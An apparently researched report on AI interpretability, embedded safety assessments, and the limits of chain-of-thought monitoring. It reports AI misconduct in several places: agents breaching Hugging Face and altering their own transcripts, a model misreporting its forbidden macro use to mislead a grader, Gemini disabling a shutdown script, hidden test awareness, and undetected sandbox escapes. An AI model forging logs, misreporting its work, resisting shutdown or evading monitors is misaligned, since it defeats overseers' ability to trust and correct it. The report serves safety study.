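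OpenAI has focused on a different measurement, chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Its system cards include monitorability scores, and it has added them to the older cards for GPT-5.4 thinking, GPT-5.2 thinking, GPT-5 thinking and o3. It has also released code and some of the test data so that other companies can report the same scores. This is not interpretability as defined here, because the monitor reads text rather than activations. But the scores have an advantage over Anthropic's experiment as a basis for decisions, because readers can compare successive models and see whether oversight is getting harder.

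### The claim that the black box was solved

Statements outside system cards have made much stronger claims. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, sent written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. It acknowledged that supporters of AI safety rules often call models black boxes, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

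This was false. Anthropic's best-known sparse autoencoder study that year was on a one-layer transformer. Nobody could explain more than a small part of what a commercial model did, and the researchers working on the problem said so.

Researchers later argued about who was to blame. The argument revived in May 2024, when Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in one of its large commercial models. One critic wrote that when politicians or the public get the idea that interpretability is solved, researchers should ask where it came from. The critic thought that announcements about interpretable features in large models had probably contributed, even if the papers listed what remained to be done. The critic asked researchers to write defensively, so that their results would be harder to misuse, but conceded that this might take more effort than it was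 worth.

Others thought this was unfair to Anthropic. Olah had just told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, although he also said that the one that had seemed scariest "no longer seems like a roadblock". One reader concluded that the firm was lying to governments and that Anthropic's hype had not misled it.

Anthropic's defenders are right that its large-model results cannot have caused Andreessen Horowitz's claim, because the firm made the claim months before Anthropic published them. The firm also had a financial reason to argue against regulation, whatever interpretability researchers had found. Their work gave it something to cite, and without that work it would probably have used another argument. The episode is good evidence that people with an interest in deployment will exaggerate interpretability results to lawmakers, but much weaker evidence that lawmakers believe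 them.

### The dispute over clean neurons

A case from October 2026 is more difficult because an interpretability researcher made the strong claims. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misjudged how tangled neural networks are. Cammarata works at Goodfire and earlier helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. If that is correct, individual neurons are a poor guide to what the network represents, and researchers first need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the features.

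Cammarata now thinks this explanation was wrong for the examples that made it popular. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. But according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He argues that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common.

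He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. In the new version, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata's numbers for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of the neurons had one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative responses count separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He argues that many neurons that look polysemantic have grown outward from a single idea. One began by detecting the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and eventually also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

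Cammarata labels the essay a working hypothesis and explains in a note that the percentages depend on how many of a neuron's weak responses are counted and on what counts as a single thing. He asks readers to treat any overall score as a rough indication. Yet the claim under the title is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many more people will have repeated that claim than read the note.

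The response was enthusiastic, with one researcher calling the essay a major moment in scientific history, but specialists were less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the reactions reported by *MIT Technology Review*, which interviewed Cammarata. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public too rosy a view of the field. Chris Potts of Stanford, usually a defender of interpretability, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of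 neurons matter.

Ninety per cent and 0.01% look like a flat contradiction, but they measure different things. One of the neurons in the essay responds to text about the Titanic. That label indicates what the neuron detects, but doesn't explain why a model gives a particular answer about the ship, which depends on many neurons and on how they affect one another. Suppose an answer depends on 100 neurons and each label has a 97% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 labels are right is

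0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Researchers would then still have to explain the connections. Hilton's figure must be a rough judgement, as nobody has an agreed way to count a model's inner workings, but he is right that labelled neurons are a long way from an explained model.

Another objection concerns Goodfire's choice of texts. Goodfire reports in a companion post that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but asked which texts had been used, arguing that the choice matters a great deal because people wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour. The blogger proposed testing the method on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat safeguards and on made-up patterns that a model has to learn as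 it reads, and added that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than a person could by just reading the prompt.

Dangerous behaviour could easily be too rare to show up in a model's average loss. If the model's predictions went completely wrong on one token in 100,000, its average loss would hardly change.

The essay may also have mattered to people who make decisions about AI systems. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership. Altman could have been interested for many reasons, including better products, and nothing suggests that he thought OpenAI's models were safer because of the work. But the talks did begin with a safety problem. OpenAI's leaders met Goodfire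 several times over the summer, according to The Information, as staff tried to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the firm.

### Goodfire and the embedded assessments at OpenAI

The breaches included an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September 2026, after details came out, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations whose staff would work inside the company and examine how it trains, tests and monitors its models. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions with the assessors' own.

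| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the run and monitoring data |
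| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs, and work on alignment | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |

Goodfire is the only one of the four whose assignment is mainly interpretability, and its assignment is the least like an audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work, which says the findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability, but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

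There is nothing wrong with interpretability companies doing contract work for AI developers. If Goodfire found that a training run was teaching a model to cheat, for example, OpenAI could repair the run, and its users would be better off. It would be a problem if OpenAI later cited the same tools as independent evidence that the finished model does not cheat, because its engineers would already have used the readings to decide what to fix. Critics of training on a model's internals want to preserve checks that have not been used in training this way.

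Goodfire's commercial ties also make its independence harder to establish. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down when OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, because it believed it could be more valuable on its own, but a future sale or a larger contract remains possible. Its investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Goodfire therefore has reasons to please both companies, and readers have no way to check whether these incentives cancel out.

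OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures, cool-off periods and delays before publication. Transluce, a nonprofit assessor, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member embedded there and can screen them for conflicts of interest. The ban on payment does more than this screening to protect the public from an assessor that wants to keep a client, because the screening mostly protects OpenAI from its assessors.

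The limits on publication determine what outsiders can learn. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of confidential material. Transluce also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious fault in an unreleased model, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board would get the complete findings, but Transluce could not tell the public, who might want to know before the model comes out.

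Apollo Research obtained somewhat different terms, under which OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce has a comparable right and will list the access it requested but did not get.

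These rights directly remedy false reassurance, because a reader who learns that assessors could not examine a system will not assume that it passed.

OpenAI also published seven principles for outside assessments in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of them is to give a company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers usually give software companies time to do this, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay makes less sense for a general tendency such as deception, where there may be no quick fix and publication gives attackers little help.

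Many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

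By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported a more specific worry from Nightingale researchers, that the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. Even if Apollo honestly reported inconclusive results, OpenAI could still say publicly that outside experts had spent four months inside the company. Mowshowitz's position seems the fairest for now. He welcomed the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but insisted that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

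### Telling evidence from reassurance

An interpretability result is evidence for releasing a model only if a different result was possible and would have changed what somebody did. Companies already treat some findings this way, but the two examples here come from models' behavior rather than their activations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff gave a long-running model limited internal use and saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring that follows a whole task before restoring limited access. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had crossed a threshold for "Critical" cyber capability already defined in its safety framework, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

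To play the same role, an interpretability test needs a threshold that the developer states before seeing the result. Otherwise almost any number can look acceptable afterwards. In an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5, a developer might commit to delaying release if serious misbehaviour exceeds 1% of runs once test awareness is suppressed. That threshold would also determine how many runs are needed. If 50 runs show no misbehaviour, the true rate could easily be 3% or 4%. The developer would need about 300 runs without misbehaviour to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

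Readers also need to know how often the tool is wrong. Let π be the probability, before the test, that a model has some hidden flaw. Let d be the chance that the tool detects the flaw if it is there, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm if it isn't. If the tool finds nothing, the remaining probability of a flaw is

P(flaw | nothing found) = (1 − d)π / [(1 − d)π + (1 − f)(1 − π)]

Suppose the prior probability of a flaw, π, is 10% and the false-alarm rate, f, is 5%. If a tool that detects 95% of flaws finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls to about 0.6%. If the tool detects only half of flaws, the probability falls to 5.5%. If the detection rate, d, is also 5%, the tool flags flawed and sound models equally often, and the probability stays at 10%. A developer could write "we found no sign of the flaw" in all three cases. Researchers can estimate d by planting flaws in models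 and counting how many a tool finds, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

Someone must also be able to act on a bad result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and warns that this may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI's published terms provide for reports and ways to settle disputes, but give no assessor a veto. The nearest thing to a veto is the power to delay releases, which OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The committee will receive Transluce's full findings.

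Goodfire's work could meet much of this standard without a veto. OpenAI could plant ten known faults in a training run without telling Goodfire what they were, then publish how many Goodfire's researchers found and how many false alarms they raised. A clean report on a later run would deserve some weight if they had found nine of the faults, but if they had found only two, OpenAI would have a good reason to leave the report out of its system card.

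## What interpretability has achieved on safety tasks

The safety-washing charge assumes that interpretability has reduced risk very little, and a tool reduces risk only by what it adds to simpler methods. If Goodfire's researchers found nine of ten faults planted in a training run, OpenAI would know that their tools work, but not whether it needed them, because its own engineers might also have found nine by reading the model's answers.

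A fair test therefore gives every method the same task and includes a black-box baseline, a method that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It also uses data unlike the examples used to build the tool. A probe trained on direct requests for bomb instructions may learn only to detect the word "bomb" and miss a request disguised as a chemistry lesson. In early 2025, several groups ran tests close to this standard, and sparse autoencoders, then the field's most popular tool, did poorly.

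### Sparse autoencoders and simpler probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests with two kinds of probe. The ordinary kind, a dense linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation vector, w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The other kind replaces x with a handful of SAE features:

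p = σ(Σ_{j∈S} w_j z_j + b)

Here z_j is the strength of feature j, and the set S contains only k features. The team expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar data. A dense probe can use thousands of numbers, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few readable features has fewer chances to do that.

The unfamiliar data were new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The dense probe was nearly perfect even on these. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even its training examples. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Dense probes also did worse when the team gave them the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the reconstruction must have lost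 some information about harmful intent. After this and similar work, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a broader test on more than 100 datasets, under conditions chosen to favour SAEs: few examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. In every condition, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe. They did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not reliably improve the combined result. SAEs also seemed good at exposing poor data and spurious correlations, but the researchers got similar results with simpler tools.

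*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reported that the researchers' findings had become substantially more negative since a first report a few months earlier. It also warned that an SAE's reconstruction error might be a poor guide to its usefulness. This mattered because the field had put much of its effort into lowering that error.

Goodfire, which builds SAE-based tools, disputes how much these tests prove. Its *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, about finding personal information in text, argues that researchers have mostly tested SAEs on clean labels and familiar data, which may hide their value in messier settings. This is a reasonable objection to some of the tests, but a weak one to a study that deliberately corrupted labels and shifted the data.

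The linear probe that beat the SAEs also uses a model's activations, so none of this counts against interpretability as a whole. Evaluating the safety-washing charge requires comparing probes with methods that use only text.

### Prompting, steering and the dead salmon

The benchmark AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, made that kind of comparison for steering. Each method had to make one of Google's small Gemma models bring a given concept into its answer while still following an unrelated instruction. A language model graded the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and combined the grades as a harmonic mean:

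score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any grade makes the whole score zero, so a steered model that writes fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question scores zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 out of 2 on average, compared with about 0.17 for steering with SAE features and about 0.24 for steering with a simpler vector, the difference between average activations with and without the concept. The simpler vector was also among the best methods for detecting concepts, while SAEs again did poorly.

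AxBench is strong evidence against using SAE steering for things a prompt can do, since prompting takes almost no effort. But prompting can't do some safety tasks, such as suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing it raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The 0% rate from black-box testing was therefore misleading. Even here, though, SAE features did no better than simple steering vectors.

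Another kind of baseline is a network with random, untrained weights, which has learned nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because their analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues (December 2025), points out that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, SAEs, maps of which inputs matter, and even experiments that intervene on the network have produced plausible explanations of untrained networks.

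Chance alone can produce many such findings. Suppose a researcher searches 100,000 features for ones that respond to lies, and each irrelevant feature has a one in 10,000 chance of looking convincing. The search will turn up about ten convincing features even if the network represents nothing about lying. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. An obvious first step is to run the same tool on an untrained copy of the network and report the difference. The paper does not show that explanations of trained networks are wrong, but a convincing label is very weak evidence until someone has made that comparison.

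### Probes that look for misuse

Interpretability's clearest practical success is the misuse probe. In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, then tested them on realistic conversations from other sources. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, and needed roughly a millionth of the computation. The main model has already computed the activations to answer the user, so the probe only has to multiply and add.

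Misuse probes are harder to make work in real products. János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones. A harmful passage can be a few hundred tokens in a prompt of many thousands, so it barely changes the output of a probe that averages over all of them. They designed probes that respond to the strongest evidence anywhere in the text, and found that these probes also needed varied training data. The best system for the computation it required used a probe first and a language model for uncertain cases. Google has since used misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

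The saving from such a two-stage system is easy to work out. If the probe costs c₁ per exchange, the larger classifier costs c₂, and the probe passes on a share q of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + q c₂

If a probe needs almost no computation and sends only 2% of exchanges to a larger classifier, checking every exchange takes about a fiftieth of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on all of them. Anthropic combined probes with a two-stage design in its Constitutional Classifiers++, announced in January 2026. The system needed one-fortieth of the computation of the company's single large classifier and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The probes account for only part of these results, since a small text classifier could also do the first screening.

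The drawback is that the larger classifier never checks requests the probe lets through. If the probe catches 95% of harmful requests and the classifier catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches about 90%. A developer can lower the probe's threshold to send more traffic to the classifier, but this reduces the saving.

So the advantage of probes over black-box methods is mostly that they cost less to run. This still improves safety, because a company is much more likely to check every message when the check is nearly free. But training a probe takes very little understanding of the model, since nobody has to know how Gemini represents a cyberattack to train a probe that detects one. The result supports interpretability in the broad sense, but it gives little support to the claim that safety requires reverse-engineering models.

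### The auditing game

Deception is the harder case. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a test for it by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it.

The model's objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. A team won by discovering the shared reason for this odd behaviour.

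Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. This result doesn't isolate the benefit of interpretability over a black-box baseline, because the successful teams also had the training data, which contained the fictional study in plain English.

Later experiments suggest that the data mattered more. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an SAE may therefore have been working as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. When they gave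 agents the original training text and an ordinary search tool, the agents often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

A developer can search its own data without an SAE. Interpretability would add much more when the incriminating text is rare or when no particular text is responsible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also ran the game without the training data.

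### Natural language autoencoders

Their tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation in ordinary sentences. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to recreate the vector. Training reduces the average squared error:

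L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. The reasoning is that a text must contain much of the information in the activation if another network can rebuild the activation from it. To give the error a meaningful scale, the team compares it with the error from guessing the average activation every time:

fraction explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

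This formula doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could invent a private code. Some early runs did degenerate into garbled text while their scores went up. To prevent this, the team first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the text's plain meaning.

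Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an agent with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), but without the training data, found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one containing chocolate, and found NLA explanations identifying this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

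This is at least a fourfold improvement, and still a high failure rate. If attempts were independent and succeeded 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

compared with at most 26% for agents without an NLA. But the auditor of a real model would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and no answer key. The result also depends on details that an auditor might not get right in advance. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the network did not mention reward models at all, although one near the middle did. When agents could search the pretraining text, the NLA gave no benefit. It also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual quirks.

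Anthropic used NLAs on real models too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations contained the word "Russian" long before the answer began, as though the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. These explanations led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro that its instructions had forbidden, then added a line to its script saying that it had used none. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but the NLA explanation described it as a way to mislead a grader.

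The most useful finding is that models can recognise a test without saying so. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, NLA explanations showed signs of test awareness in 16% of transcripts, but the model didn't mention it in any of them. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% on real conversations. When the team rewrote tests to look more realistic, the signs became rarer or stayed at the same level.

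These percentages are useful for comparisons but do not measure the model's belief that it is being tested. The team read explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if even one suggested the model suspected a test, so reading 100 tokens would have produced higher percentages. On a blackmail scenario, the NLA explanations showed less test awareness than the model had openly expressed, because most of the 50 tokens fell outside the relevant passage.

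NLAs also produce false claims. Given a text on Korean history, one named a source that was not in the text. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the text, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model was planning. They trust themes more than details, look for claims that recur over several tokens, and confirm findings with another method before relying on them.

The black-box comparison is also incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the whole conversation would probably do well on most of the basic tests they used to track NLA quality. They also acknowledge that an auditor could ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. They prefer NLAs because the model might lie, or might work out the answer only when asked. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shows how often asking would be enough.

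A wider test published earlier in 2026 was less favourable to interpretability. AuditBench consists of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, which they deny when asked. Its developers gave an AI agent different tools for finding these behaviours. Tools that examined the models' internals could help, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent. The test came before NLAs, so it does not show how they would compare, but it is a reason not to judge the field by one game that Anthropic designed and has now used several times.

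### Is reverse-engineering the wrong goal?

By May 2025 the SAE results had already persuaded some critics to give up on the original aim of mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued for doing so in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), comparing large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary that leaves out rare cases is also of little use for safety, because those cases are often the dangerous ones.

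Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent" and want fewer resources for it. They list a decade of disappointments. One method highlighted the parts of an image that seemed to matter to a classifier, but the highlighting barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind spent months on one circuit in its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the explanation weakened when the format of the task changed slightly.

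Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strong against the hope of a complete account of a model, but weaker against partial uses of interpretability. An auditor may only need to know whether a model recognised a test, and the answer can be short however large the model is. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept something close to this. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It studies patterns across many neurons and uses them to make models more honest or harder to jailbreak. Linear probes and steering vectors are similar methods, so the evidence from misuse detection fits their view well. They therefore reject only one branch of interpretability as this report defines it.

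Nanda took a more moderate position that same month in his post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He no longer expected anyone to prove a model honest by examining its internals, because the tools make errors and researchers cannot show that they have found everything. He thought black-box methods could not provide high reliability either, so he wanted developers to use them alongside interpretability. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, summarised the hope as spotting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and relying on other techniques for the rest.

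How much an extra layer of defence helps depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. If two monitors each miss a share m of bad actions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

m² + ρ m(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 20% of the cases they should catch, using both reduces the miss rate to 4% if their misses are independent, but only to 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A weak probe can therefore be valuable if it catches cases that a text monitor misses, while even a fairly accurate probe can add almost nothing if it catches only the same cases. Most published comparisons rank the methods by accuracy, which does not show how much a probe would add to a text monitor.

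In December 2025, Nanda's team went further and announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering, which they thought was still far out of reach. They now start with a problem that matters for safety and choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that would show progress on that problem. They try prompting, probes and other simple methods before anything more complex. They criticised their own work on SAEs because they had spent much of 2024 improving measures such as reconstruction error without learning what SAEs were good for. They still consider SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but recommend simpler methods when researchers already know what they want to detect.

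Some readers replied that this was the wrong way to judge understanding. One commenter asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be used for, and complained that much of AI safety now aimed for small improvements that could never solve the problem. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team agreed that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and wanted part of the field to continue it. But they thought too many researchers already preferred it.

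*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, makes the sharper objection that a field cannot serve both standards, because the measurable one crowds out the other, and that NLAs fail both. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. The criticism seems right about NLAs as an explanation of mechanism, but it is too strong about their usefulness, since researchers checked the training data and found the faulty translations there.

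*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new approach but warns that any proxy task drifts from the real goal once people optimise for it. Nanda's team had already given the same warning. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by detecting the thought "I should lie now" in a model, yet completely miss a model that lies strategically. So proxy tasks don't remove the need for understanding. But if a researcher can't name any task that a new insight should help with, others have little reason to believe it.

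### Reading what models write

For safety purposes, the main alternative to interpretability is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Segerie argued in 2023 that this would work better than examining activations, and for about three years experience mostly supported him.

In an example from DeepMind's own work, researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve mathematics problems at a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish. The terminal contained a shutdown script that the model could disable, and sometimes it did, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning first and found that this behavior, which looked like self-preservation, came from confusion over two instructions it could not both follow. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied,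 so they never needed to examine its activations.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a more serious case. OpenAI later reported that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He attributes their absence partly to the tools being immature. The investigators also couldn't query the model, so they could not have used such tools after the event.

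METR found that the agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out more skilful forgeries. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, wrote for METR that AI systems still seemed bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that they had left plenty of evidence of recent incidents in their reasoning and logs. He wanted developers to treat the systems that record this evidence as critical security equipment, in case the agents got better at hiding what they did.

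Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their written reasoning was new and fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models could rarely shape their reasoning on request. By November, its researchers were less confident. Better pretraining and some design changes help models reason without writing, and reinforcement learning can help them control what they write. The researchers concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models would become harder to monitor this way as they grew more intelligent.

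The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the strongest evidence on 2 December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. If a model can do that much without writing, it could also plan considerable misbehaviour without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

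Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this remained difficult over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this without instructions.

Another result attracted more attention but provides less evidence about written reasoning. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the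 most complicated steps.

Segerie's claim therefore described 2023 to 2026 well but looks like a worse guide to what comes next. Still, interpretability may not be ready to take over, since AISI judged in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods could not yet fully replace readable reasoning.

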